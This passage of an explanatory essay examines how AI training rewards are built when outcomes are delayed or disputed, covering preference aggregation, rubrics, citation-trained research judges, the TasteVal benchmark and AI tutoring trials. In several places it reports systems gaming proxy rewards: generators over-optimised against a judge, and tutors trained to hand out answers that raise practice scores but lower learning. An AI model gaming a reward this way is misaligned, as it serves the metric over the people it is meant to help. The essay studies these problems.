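Raters also differ from one another, and an ordinary reward model combines their judgements without anyone choosing a rule. The formula given earlier, which predicts a rater's choice from the scores of the two texts, is called the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each text has one score for everybody and that raters deviate from it only by chance. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that when raters really disagree, and every pair of options is equally likely to come up, the fitted scores rank the options by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average win rate against the others.

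Suppose five reviewers rank three research proposals. Three reviewers rank them A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A.

| Proposal | Share of comparisons won | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% |

The reward model scores B highest, although three of the five reviewers prefer A to B. B may be a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But A would come first if the data excluded proposal C, which nobody wants to fund.

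The reviewers can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If A's three supporters pretend that B is the worst proposal, B's average falls to 40%, C's rises to 50% and A wins with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that anyone whose comparisons train a model has the same incentive.

A Borda count also does not reflect how much each person cares. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on university admissions and can mention the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from poor families. Suppose the information is a slight nuisance to the 80% of users who are well off (−1 each) and a great help to the rest (+20 each). The average benefit is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2, but 80% of the comparisons favor omitting the information, so training teaches the chatbot to omit it.

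Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only who preferred what can always recover the average benefit, even with unlimited comparisons. The learned ranking does match the average benefit if people's disagreements follow the same pattern for every option, but they don't when the options include grants for poor students. Asking people how strongly they feel would reveal more, but it would also give more influence to whoever has, or claims to have, the most extreme preferences.

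The same thing happens when raters apply different standards. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public Anthropic dataset in which raters judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each half and a third on both, then tested all three on pairs of answers to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing harm. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer higher in 52.4% of cases. The harmlessness model did so in only 3.7%, but it was no better than chance at picking the more helpful of two harmless answers. The model trained on both scored the harmful answer higher in 25.1% of cases.

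As a remedy, they fitted a model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, and ranked answers by the bottom of the range. An answer that some standards rate highly and others very badly therefore ranks low. One version preferred the harmful answer in 13.4% of cases and was only slightly worse at recognising helpful ones (66.2% against 68.2%). The tests covered reward models, not chatbots trained on them, so they don't show how a finished assistant would behave, but they do show that two standards which look compatible in the data can conflict under pressure.

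In practice, one score reflects far more than two standards. In his lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, as well as the rater's culture and the design of the rating page. He thinks hardly any of the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions hold in RLHF, because preferences change while people are rating and depend on how the question is framed.

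### Rubrics

In 2025 and 2026, developers increasingly used rubrics for tasks without a checkable answer. A rubric is a list of criteria with points attached, much like a teacher's marking scheme. An expert or a language model writes the list, often a separate one for each task. A judge model then decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the sum of the points:

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ) / (sum of the positive weights)

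Here cᵢ is 1 if the answer meets criterion i and 0 if it doesn't, and wᵢ is the number of points for that criterion, which is negative for faults. A rubric for research proposals might give 5 points for a hypothesis that an experiment could refute, 3 for a suitable control group, 2 for a realistic budget and −4 for misquoting earlier work. A proposal with a refutable hypothesis, a realistic budget and a misquotation scores (5 + 2 − 4) / 10 = 0.3.

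OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) scores models' answers in 5,000 medical conversations against criteria from 262 physicians. OpenAI found that its judge model agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal and colleagues trained models on rubric scores, and these models did better on HealthBench than models trained on a judge's direct rating of each answer. The best version gave the judge model the whole rubric and asked for one overall score instead of adding up the points, so nobody could inspect how the judge weighted the criteria.

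Rubrics make the values explicit. Anyone who reads the example above can object that a control group deserves more than 3 points, but nobody can make that kind of objection to a reward model's score of 0.3. The total is still a weighted sum, though, so it has the weakness already described. In this rubric, a proposal with a realistic budget and a control group earns as many points as one with only a testable hypothesis, even though many scientists would consider the hypothesis indispensable. The rubric's author can add a criterion for this combination, but has to think of it first. Because the criteria describe the proposal, a perfect score only shows that the proposal has the features the author expects good research to have.

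### Values without a common scale

Some philosophers object to any weights, however well chosen. Isaiah Berlin argued that values such as liberty, equality and mercy are often incommensurable, meaning that no common measure exists for ranking them. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) applies this to AI training and concludes that no right weights exist, so searching for them is misguided.

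Suppose a board has no preference between a cheaper tuberculosis test and a study of how a protein folds. If it considered them equal, making the test slightly cheaper would lead it to prefer the test. Often the board remains just as unsure, which shows that it wasn't indifferent but had no ranking of the two projects. This is a failure of completeness, and Bowling and colleagues acknowledge the difference between being indifferent and having no preference.

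The usual reply is that the board has to fund something. If it chooses consistently over many such cases, an observer can construct a ranking that fits all its choices, so the board might as well write that ranking down. Inconsistent choices can leave the board worse off. If it swaps the cheaper test for the protein study, and then the study for the original test, it ends up with a worse version of the test it started with. Spizzirri accepts much of this. He says a system that keeps its values separate must still pick one action, which requires an implicit weighting, an arbitrary choice or asking a person each time.

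The reply is sound, but it helps a reward setter less than it seems to, because the ranking is derived from the choices and training needs it beforehand. Two boards could each choose consistently for ten years and end up with different rankings, without either having made a mistake that better information would have corrected. The ranking also needn't be a weighted sum. But even if Berlin is right that no weights are uniquely correct, some are clearly wrong, such as those that give the child's health no weight in a tutor's reward.

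Using a single number may also change what people value. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes value capture, in which people with rich or still developing values enter a setting that offers a simplified, usually numerical version of those values, and they adopt the simple version. People who start counting steps to get healthier may come to care about the count, and scholars who wanted to understand something may come to care about citations. Value capture differs from Goodhart's law, which can apply even when people's values stay the same. A teacher who drills pupils for a test may know that they aren't learning much, but after value capture the teacher would think that learning means getting high marks.

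Late judgements lose much of their use as a check if people base them on the score that set the reward. Suppose a tutor earns its reward from a weekly progress score, which parents and pupils also see. Ten years later, a researcher asks them whether the tutoring was worthwhile, and many look at the score before answering. They report that it went well, and the developer takes this to confirm that the score was a good proxy. The developer could lower this risk by hiding the score, but parents and pupils would then find it harder to object to the weights it gives to different values.

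### Weights chosen before anyone has seen the trade-off

The search-agent developers could test the weight on their bonus before they used it. According to *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, they tried several weights on saved attempts, 3,840 in the main sample, and counted how often the bonus reversed the order of two attempts. These counts helped them choose a weight of 0.25. To do the same for ten-year research projects, a developer would need thousands of finished projects with a record of every value that mattered.

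Without such records, people choose weights by thinking about familiar cases, and training then leads to unfamiliar ones. Suppose parents say that one point of independence is worth two exam points. They probably have in mind an ordinary child who does fairly well on both. The weighted sum applies that exchange rate at every level of independence, so a tutor that can gain three exam points for each point of independence lost will keep trading until the child has no independence left. The parents would have stopped much earlier, but nobody asked them about that case because in 2026 nobody knew it would come up. Vamplew and colleagues argue more generally that people can't be expected to specify an AI system's rewards correctly in one go.

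Delay causes another problem if some values pay off sooner than others. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) imagines an agent that chooses each day between work and play. Play is worth 0.5 and work 0.3, but the agent discounts play by a factor of 0.5 per day and work by only 0.9. Adding up the two values gives

- always play: 1.00
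- always work: 3.00
- play today, then always work: 0.5 + 0.9 × 3.00 = 3.20
- play for two days, then always work: 3.18

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent does the same calculation and again decides to play first, so it ends up playing every day, which is the worst of the four plans. Both sets of preferences are reasonable. The problem comes from adding them again each day with the same weights.

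Pitis proves that no fixed weights can avoid this in general when objectives have different discount factors. Each weight has to change over time in proportion to its objective's discount factor. After the first day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work 0.9, so the agent starts working. If a tutor balances today's enjoyment against skills at 25, the reward for the same enjoyable lesson should therefore depend on how long the tutoring has gone on.

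The agent now sticks to its plan, but only because its first-day preferences govern every later day. Similarly, a tutor would teach a 17-year-old according to priorities that someone set when she was seven. As a compromise, Pitis suggests letting the influence of old preferences fade gradually. In a variant of his example, the agent's preferences shift over the first ten days towards occasional play. If each day's weights are 90% inherited preferences and 10% current ones, the agent plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day. Judged by the first day's preferences, this plan is worth 3.105 out of a possible 3.200, compared with 2.635 if the agent considers only its current preferences.

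In this example, leaving room for later preferences loses fairly little. But Pitis assumes that the agent always knows what the new preferences are, whereas a tutoring company would have to ask. The company could also only reweight values that it had measured from the start. If the pupil decides at 17 that friendships mattered more than either exams or independence, the company won't be able to tell from its record of exam results and independence how the tutoring affected those friendships.

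## Research taste as a training goal

The tutoring company kept no record of what turned out to matter. Better records exist for science, where databases cover more than a century of citations and some conferences publish their reviewers' scores. In 2026, several groups used such records, or scientists' own ratings, to train AI systems to recognise good research before anyone knew the result. Researchers call this ability research taste, or scientific taste.

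*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret their results. It treats implementation, meaning writing the code and running the experiments, as separate. The abilities that make up research taste get feedback at very different speeds. If the medical charity's AI system picks the cheaper tuberculosis test over the protein study, the charity may need ten years to find out whether that was right. When the system then decides which of two antibodies to try first for the test, the laboratory can report back within a week. A developer can therefore reward good experimental design quickly, provided somebody has already chosen the problem and a way to score progress on it, but may have to wait years to learn whether the problem was a good choice.

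### A judge that learns from citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, describe taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with the potential for long-term impact, and they measure impact by citations. In their formal definition, the impact of a paper p is

I(p) = E[c₁(p)] + E[c₂(p)] + E[c₃(p)] + …

where c₁(p) is the number of new citations in the first year after publication, c₂(p) the number in the second year, and so on. The sum never ends, so nobody can observe it. Tong and colleagues use the citations that a paper has collected so far.

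They started with 2.1 million papers posted up to 2024 on the public archive arXiv. They paired papers from the same subfield and roughly the same date, because older papers have had more time to collect citations and some fields cite more than others. The paper with more citations counted as the better one. They kept a pair only if the gap was at least 8 citations and at least 30% of the higher count, so a pair with 10 and 20 citations qualified but a pair with 100 and 120 didn't. This left 720,341 pairs, 83% of them from physics.

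A language model then read the two titles, abstracts and dates, reasoned in writing, and predicted which paper had more citations. It received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is a verifiable reward for a question about influence because, as in training on settled forecasting questions, the answer is already on record.

Tong and colleagues showed the trained judge each pair of papers twice, swapping their order the second time, and counted an answer as correct only if the judge was right both times. A model that always picks the first paper therefore scores zero, while one that guesses but picks the same paper both times scores about 50%. The table shows the results for their best judge, which they trained from an open model with 30 billion parameters.

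| What the judge had to predict | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Reviewers' scores at a machine-learning conference | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Citations, biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |

On the first test, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without special training. The judge's lead of 11 pairs in 1,000 could easily be chance, and GPT-5.4 did better on computer science. The judge's improvement over the untrained model is much larger and appears in every test.

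The test on 2025 papers is the most informative because the training data ended in 2024. For 194 of those pairs, the papers also appeared after the release of the model the judge started from, so it can't have memorised them. Training still raised its accuracy on these pairs from 69.6% to 81.4%. Fame doesn't explain the result either, because the judge never saw the authors' names and training helped by a similar amount when both papers in a pair shared an author.

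But Tong and colleagues counted the citations of the 2025 papers on 22 July 2026, when the papers were between about seven and nineteen months old. The test shows that the judge can predict which new papers will be popular early on. It also used clear cases, in which one paper had at least twice as many citations as the other. (The pairs with reviewers' scores were clearer still, since they came from the top and bottom tenths of each year's submissions.)

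### A generator that learns from the judge

Tong and colleagues next used a smaller version of the judge, with an accuracy of 77.3%, to train a second model to propose research. This model read the title and abstract of a highly cited 2025 paper and wrote a group of follow-up ideas. The judge compared every idea with every other idea in its group, and each idea's reward was its win rate:

rᵢ = (number of other ideas in the group that idea i beats) / (G − 1)

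Here G is the number of ideas in the group. In a group of eight, an idea that beats five of the other seven scores 5/7, or about 0.71. This is the Borda count again, with the judge model as the only voter.

Comparing two ideas is easier than scoring one alone, but a win rate shows only how an idea ranks within its group. The average reward in every group is one half, however good or bad the ideas are. An idea that beats seven others gets a reward of 1 whether those seven are poor or excellent.

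To test the training, Tong and colleagues asked three language models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) which ideas had the higher potential impact and took a majority vote. The trained 30-billion-parameter generator's ideas beat those of its untrained version for 81.5% of the seed papers. They did about as well as the three graders' own ideas, winning 54.2% of those comparisons on average.

A control experiment makes the first figure less impressive. When the reward came from a language model that had not been trained on citations, the generator still beat its original version 73.0% of the time. That accounts for 23 of the 31.5 points above an even result, so training the judge on citations added only 8.5. For seed papers from later in 2025, it added 12.5. Much of the gain may therefore come from producing ideas that language models in general rate highly. Nobody carried out any of the ideas,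 and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation may not fully reflect potential impact.

### What a citation count measures

Researchers cite a paper because they built on it, but also because it is well known, provides a convenient dataset or contains a mistake they want to correct. Tong and colleagues' judge, trained only on citations, was even better at predicting online attention, which they say is not a measure of scientific quality. The judge may have learned to spot fashionable topics or good work, and it is hard to tell which from these data because both attract citations and online attention.

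Time is a bigger problem for a long-term reward. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science*, studied papers that go almost unnoticed for years before citations surge. They draw a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to those in its best year, then add up how far the actual count falls below the line:

B = sum over years t of (line at t − citations in year t) / max(1, citations in year t)

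Suppose a paper gets no citations in years 0 to 4 and ten in year 5, its best year. The straight line from year 0 to year 5 passes through 2, 4, 6 and 8 in the years between, so B = 20. A paper whose citations climb by two a year has a B of 0. Ke and colleagues studied 22 million papers from more than a century and found a continuous range of delays, with no natural boundary between ordinary papers and sleeping beauties. They concluded that delayed recognition is not exceptional. Many of the most striking cases became important outside the discipline they were published in.

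A judge that learns from early counts would get these cases wrong. If a developer labels the two imaginary papers at the end of year 3, the steady one has 12 citations and the sleeper has none. Training then rewards the judge for picking the steady paper, even if the sleeper goes on to collect 40 citations a year. Early citations are a surrogate for lasting influence. Tong and colleagues list this among their limitations and suggest that modeling how citations develop over time might help.

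Peer review is another way to predict influence, and its record is mixed. Li and Agha's *Big Names or Big Ideas* (2015) examined more than 130,000 grants funded by the US National Institutes of Health and found that a reviewers' score one standard deviation worse was associated with about 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall's reply, *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (2016), reanalysed the 102,740 grants that reviewers had placed in the best 20% of applications and found that the scores barely distinguished the more productive grants from the others.

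Both can be right. Reviewers may be able to tell a strong proposal from a mediocre one without being able to rank the strong ones, and funders mostly have to choose among strong ones. Training on a judge's score has the same difficulty. After many updates, the judge scores nearly all of the generator's proposals highly, so the reward depends on fine distinctions among the top proposals. Fang and colleagues found reviewers' scores least useful for such distinctions, and Tong and colleagues tested only pairs with large gaps.

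### Scientists' ratings as a reward

Asking scientists avoids the wait for citations. For *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) contacted the scientists who wrote 121,640 recent preprints, mostly in biology and medicine, and 6,749 took part. A language model extracted the scientific puzzle and its context from each preprint, leaving out the author's own hypothesis. Twenty-six AI models then proposed hypotheses. Each scientist received five and rated each one's novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and whether they would adopt it.

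The authors knew their problems as well as anyone, but they had already committed to an answer. They were more willing to adopt AI hypotheses that resembled their own, which they rated as less novel but more feasible and more likely to be true. The rated probability that a hypothesis was true influenced their willingness to adopt it more than twice as strongly as novelty or feasibility did (coefficients of 0.31, 0.12 and 0.13). A proposer that learned from these ratings would probably favour safe ideas close to what researchers already work on. That can be a sensible preference for a scientist with one laboratory and three years of funding, but a funder with hundreds of grants can tolerate more failures and may want a reward that gives novelty more weight.

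Existing automatic judges did badly on these data. When Bao and colleagues gave three language models the same questions as the scientists, the correlation between the models' ratings and the scientists' never exceeded 0.35. The models also scored nearly every idea a little above the middle of the scale. In a separate test, leading reward models had to pick the hypothesis that a scientist had rated higher. The best model was right in 49% to 55% of cases, depending on the quality being rated.

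Bao and colleagues then trained a 14-billion-parameter reward model on the ratings, using the Bradley-Terry formula with an extra term for how far apart two ratings were. On new pairs, the biology version was right 69% of the time for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. The social science version was right 64%, 62% and 67% of the time. For comparison, they found that two reviewers agreed on which of two submissions was better 61% of the time, based on 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences.

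The reward model predicts a scientist's ratings about as well as one reviewer predicts another's. The comparison is rough, because the reviewers judged whole papers and the model scored short hypotheses on one quality at a time. Still, it suggests that a score much above 70% may not be possible on this kind of question, because the scientists disagree too much.

GPT-5.4 could pick the more cited paper in 82% of cases, while similar judges were near chance here. One likely reason is that Tong and colleagues compared different papers with very different citation counts, whereas Bao and colleagues compared several answers to the same question. A judge can do well on the first task by recognising which topics and methods attract interest. That can't be the whole explanation, because Tong and colleagues' training still helped on 245 pairs with closely matched topics. But a research proposer also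 needs to be able to compare answers to the same question, and nobody has shown that learning from citations teaches this.

Bao and colleagues also looked for null hypotheses, which claim that one thing has no effect on another. Scientists proposed few of them, and every AI model proposed even fewer. Journals prefer positive findings, so the models' training data contain little else. A well-chosen null hypothesis can save a field years of work, but a reward that reflects what scientists published and cited will rarely favour one.

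### Learning one researcher's taste

If scientists disagree, a developer can train a separate reward for each of them. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) score every proposal on six criteria, including novelty, generality and depth, and assume that researchers share these scores but weigh them differently. Their method can also learn rules that apply only in certain situations, to capture preferences that fixed weights can't express.

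Seven researchers in quantum algorithms each compared 15 pairs of proposals for the system to learn from and 10 more to test it. Two of them made opposite choices on the same pairs. A model of the whole population's taste scored 0.680 on a scale that gives more weight to confident choices. Learning the individual's taste raised the score to 0.693, which is roughly one more correct answer across the 70 test pairs. Other methods of personalisation scored 0.642 or less. The study shows that researchers' tastes can conflict, but it is weak evidence that 15 comparisons are enough to learn them.

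During training of the population model in this study, a "teacher" model could see what later happened to a proposal, such as follow-up work and citations. It used this to correct the written instructions of a "student" model that saw only the proposal. The student chose the right proposal in 67% of pairs when the teacher had hindsight, compared with 53% when it did not. However, a panel of language models with access to the same later information decided which proposals were right, so the test measures how often the student agreed with the panel.

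Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, trained idea generators on individual taste. Two PhD researchers and three language models each rated the same 2,000 ideas. Gu and colleagues fitted a reward model to each set of ratings and measured how often it ranked pairs of new ideas in the order the two researchers preferred.

| Whose ratings trained the reward model | Agreement with PhD researcher 1 | Agreement with PhD researcher 2 |
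|---|---|---|
| PhD researcher 1 | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| PhD researcher 2 | 74.7% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.1% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60.5% | 53.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 45.8% |

The two people agreed with each other much more than with the language models. The set-up may explain part of this gap. The language models rated ideas by a scoring scheme, while the people recorded how much they liked each one. Also, only the reward models trained on the language models' ratings received a literature review as input. Even so, the table is a reason for caution about Tong and colleagues' results, because language models were the only graders there.

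Gu and colleagues then trained a small generator against each reward model. The first researcher preferred the new generator's ideas to those of GPT-4.1, a much older OpenAI model, in 19 of 30 pairs, and the second did in 17 of 30. Coin tosses would favor the new generators in at least 36 of the 60 pairs about 8% of the time, so this is weak evidence.

The reward also included penalties from a separate quality judge for faults such as invented research gaps or expected results presented as facts. Gu and colleagues tested the reward by removing parts of it in turn, using GPT-5.6 Terra both as the model whose taste was the target and as the grader. The version trained with the full reward beat the one without the quality judge in 69 of 76 comparisons, and the one without the taste reward in 51 of 76. Optimising for GPT-5.6 Terra's taste alone evidently produced ideas that GPT-5.6 Terra itself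 rated worse. This is the kind of over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. Gu and colleagues note that only carrying out the proposed studies would show their scientific impact.

### Experimental taste and the TasteVal benchmark

TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark from October 2026, measures how well a model designs experiments and learns from the results when it is given a problem. It has eight tasks in AI research and relies on neither citations nor opinions. In an example task that they published but didn't use, the model chooses training text from a large pool of raw web pages in nine languages. The goal is for a small language model trained on that text to predict new text as well as possible.

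The model under test never writes code. It describes an experiment in words, and a second AI agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, implements it, runs it on a single graphics processor and reports the result. The model then plans the next experiment, until it has used up 40 hours of processor time or 120 hours overall. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two per task, and the best attempt at each task became the baseline. A model's score is its compute multiplier:

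compute multiplier = processor hours the expert needs for a given result / processor hours the model needs for the same result

If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 models, at 2.30 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost $282 each on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, including salary.

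The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. The quality of their final results, measured against the expert's result regardless of time taken, has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. The two trends can differ because a model that matches the expert in half the time and then stops improving has a high multiplier but an ordinary result. For research with late outcomes, the slower trend seems more relevant, since a funder usually cares more about how good the eventual treatment is than about reaching a known standard sooner.

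Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 final submissions by originality. Most used existing recipes or combined published components, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. The human experts' submissions didn't either, so the tasks may not have called for invention.

The tasks are designed to give quick feedback, with scoring usually taking less than ten minutes. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that this may make the models look better than they would at the frontier of AI research. In a variant of four tasks, they hid the scoring method. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of an older model fell by a similar proportion. With so few tasks, neither drop was statistically significant, and the experts never tried the harder variant. A drop is still what one would expect, because a researcher without a score has to work out what counts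 as progress.

Jaffe and Sherburn point out that TasteVal doesn't test how well models choose problems. To use their results in a forecast of AI progress, they have to assume that this ability improves as fast as the one they measured. Under that and other assumptions, the forecast's median date for superintelligence moves from mid-2030 to late 2028. Problem choice could well improve more slowly, since developers can't give models feedback on it within ten minutes.

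### Can a learned judge replace validation?

Tong and colleagues conclude that AI can learn scientific taste from large-scale community feedback. A single citation is weak evidence, but random errors partly cancel over hundreds of thousands of pairs, and the results on new papers show that the model learned something general. A bias that affects most pairs in the same direction, such as a preference for work that catches on quickly, doesn't cancel, and with more data the model only learns that bias more precisely.

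He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned*, accept learned signals as a guide but not as proof. They compare automated research with fuzz testing, in which a program called a fuzzer looks for bugs in other software by feeding it altered inputs. Most inputs cause no crash, so the fuzzer also measures coverage, or how much of the software's code each input reaches, and further alters the inputs that reach new code. The fuzzer uses coverage to choose where to look, but only a crash or a similar failure counts as a bug. He, Wang and colleagues want AI research systems to keep the same separation. An easily obtained signal would guide the next experiment, and evidence that the system can't consult repeatedly, such as a replication or a hidden test, would determine whether it has discovered anything.

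They cite an analysis of AI agents in machine-learning competitions. The agents submitted whichever solution had scored best on their own validation data. If they had submitted the one that scored best on the hidden test, the share of their attempts that won medals would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher. No agent could have known which solution that was, so the figure is an upper limit on the gain from better selection. It does show that the solution that scores best on a guide, such as validation data, is often not the one that performs best.

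The two positions are compatible when validation is quick. A drug company could let a citation-trained judge shortlist 100 ideas, test ten in the laboratory and trust only the test results. If the outcome takes ten years, validation comes after thousands of training updates, so the learned judge has already shaped the system, whether or not anyone regards its judgments as proof. Separate validation would then prevent false claims of discovery, but not ten years of work on badly chosen projects. He and colleagues acknowledge that a final check can't make up for poor guidance. They also limit their comparison to research on a declared problem, which leaves out a scientist's decision that a different problem is worth solving.

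A third group avoids the question by choosing a task with a known answer. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, think that a reward for scientific research in general is hard, if not impossible, to define. They took 100 well-known papers, removed one results figure at a time, and trained a 27-billion-parameter agent called Faraday to reproduce the missing figure within an hour. An AI judge set the reward, using a rubric for each task that covered the experiment's design and honesty as well as the figure's appearance. To check the judge, they collected 117 rankings from 20 people who had a PhD or were working towards one. By the judge's scores, Faraday outperformed both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of tasks from papers on AI for science, a field it hadn't been trained on.

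Replication trains careful experimental work, and the result can be checked against the original figure without relying on anyone's forecast. But the task again starts from a problem that a human scientist chose, and in this case the field had already recognised its importance.

### Two case studies and the laboratories' own accounts

The most direct test is to give an AI system an open research question and ask experts to judge the result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers from a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended much the same way. Falck and colleagues cite the study as evidence that leading agents are proficient engineers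 but struggle with many of the scientific parts of replication.

Two cases can't establish a success rate. The judges were also not neutral, because each had already answered the question in their own way, and Bao and colleagues' results suggest that scientists favour ideas that resemble their own. On the other hand, the agents had an easier job than proposing research, because the authors had already picked questions worth asking.

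AI companies report that their systems do a growing share of research while people choose its direction. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company added that "people still set our research priorities". That month, Anthropic reported in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Humans supervised that work, and Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings.

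Neither statement comes from an outside observer, and a priority can shift without anyone deciding to change it. Suppose a research director has time to read ten proposals a month and an AI system picks them from a thousand. The director makes the final choice, but whoever set the system's reward has already determined which 990 nobody will read. The director would also find it hard to notice bias in the selection, because the rejected proposals produce no results to compare. If agents also take over the experiments, future directors may get less of the practice that develops researchers' judgement.

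## Human learning and well-being as a training goal

Pupils, like research directors, may lose practice when AI does the work. A pupil who gets every answer from a chatbot can hand in better exercises but learn less from them, so the developer of an AI tutor has to decide whether to reward better exercises or learning. Learning also differs from most research outcomes because it changes a person, and the developer will probably ask that same person whether the change was good.

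### Practice scores and tests without AI

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, measured both kinds of result at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute maths sessions. They worked on practice problems and then took a test without AI. One group had only the textbook and class notes. Another could also use GPT Base, which worked much like ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which, as Knowledge at Wharton describes, included input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports these results:

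| Group | Practice problems, compared with no AI | Test without AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% better | 17% worse |
| GPT Tutor | 127% better | Most of the loss disappeared |

Bastani and colleagues attribute the loss to pupils using GPT Base as a "crutch" during practice. A developer who rewarded practice scores would have preferred GPT Base to the textbook although its users learned less, which is an example of the surrogate paradox. Practice scores were also misleading for GPT Tutor. It more than doubled them, but its safeguards only removed the loss in learning. The test took place in the same session as the practice, however, so it does not show what pupils remembered a year later.

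Newer trials have tested pupils after a delay, and several found lasting gains. Stanford SCALE, a university initiative that collects education research, summarises an experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which access to AI raised scores by 7.2 percentage points immediately and by 3.9 points, about half as much, a week later.

Another trial, with more than 6,000 American middle-school pupils, separated the effect of an AI tutor from the effect of how pupils practised. Pupils used maths software for one 50-minute lesson, with or without the tutor. Half of each group also had to answer three questions in a row correctly after a mistake. FutureEd's *From the Field* reports that pupils with both the AI tutor and this repetition rule scored about 3 percentage points higher a week later than those with the conventional software. The gain was only marginally significant and came mostly from material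 they had practised.

The longest of these trials, reported in *One Click Away*, ran for two years in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Pupils used Khan Academy's AI tutor, Khanmigo, which the researchers had set up to coach them instead of giving answers. Maths achievement rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. These gains are similar to those from Khan Academy practice, so the AI tutor may have added little.

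In a university trial by Liu and colleagues, also on Stanford SCALE's list, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, which would move an average student down to about the 36th percentile. Students' activity in the university's online learning system fell by 0.90 standard deviations, so some may have used the tutor instead of the course materials.

The trials differ in age group, subject and software, so they don't give one overall effect. But the lasting gains in the school trials came from tools that made pupils keep working. The same was true in a British trial of Google's tutoring model LearnLM, where pupils solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% after help from human tutors alone. A human tutor reviewed the model's replies, according to Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes*. Eedi, which ran the trial with Google, says it involved 165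 pupils over seven weeks and describes the result as short-term transfer. None of these trials lasted long enough to show whether a seven-year-old could learn independently at 17.

### A reward for teaching

A developer who wants a tutor to teach can reward what the pupil is able to do after the conversation. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025), by Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, does this with a second language model in the role of the pupil. The tutor and the simulated pupil discuss a maths problem, and the pupil then attempts it several times. The share of correct attempts is the solve rate. Judge models also check whether the tutor gave the answer away and whether it taught well. The reward is

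r = solve rate − λ × (1 if the judges object, otherwise 0)

where λ (lambda) is a penalty that the developer chooses.

A pupil might solve the problem every time if the tutor states the answer, but only 60% of the time with good hints. With a penalty of λ = 0.25, stating the answer earns 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and the hints earn 0.60, so training teaches the tutor to give answers. With λ = 0.75, stating the answer earns only 0.25, so training favours hints. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues varied the penalty to trace this trade-off. Their tutor has 7 billion parameters and needed no human ratings, yet it performed about as well as larger commercial models such as LearnLM.

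The simulated pupil makes training fast but limits what the reward can measure. A language model's weights don't change during a conversation, so the simulated pupil keeps nothing beyond the transcript. The solve rate measures whether the conversation helps a reader solve one problem straight away. It can't distinguish a lesson a child will remember from one she will soon forget. The simulated pupil also doesn't get bored or lose confidence. A developer could use one-week test results from real pupils to predict retention, but would then depend on a surrogate again.

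### Measuring well-being after the conversation

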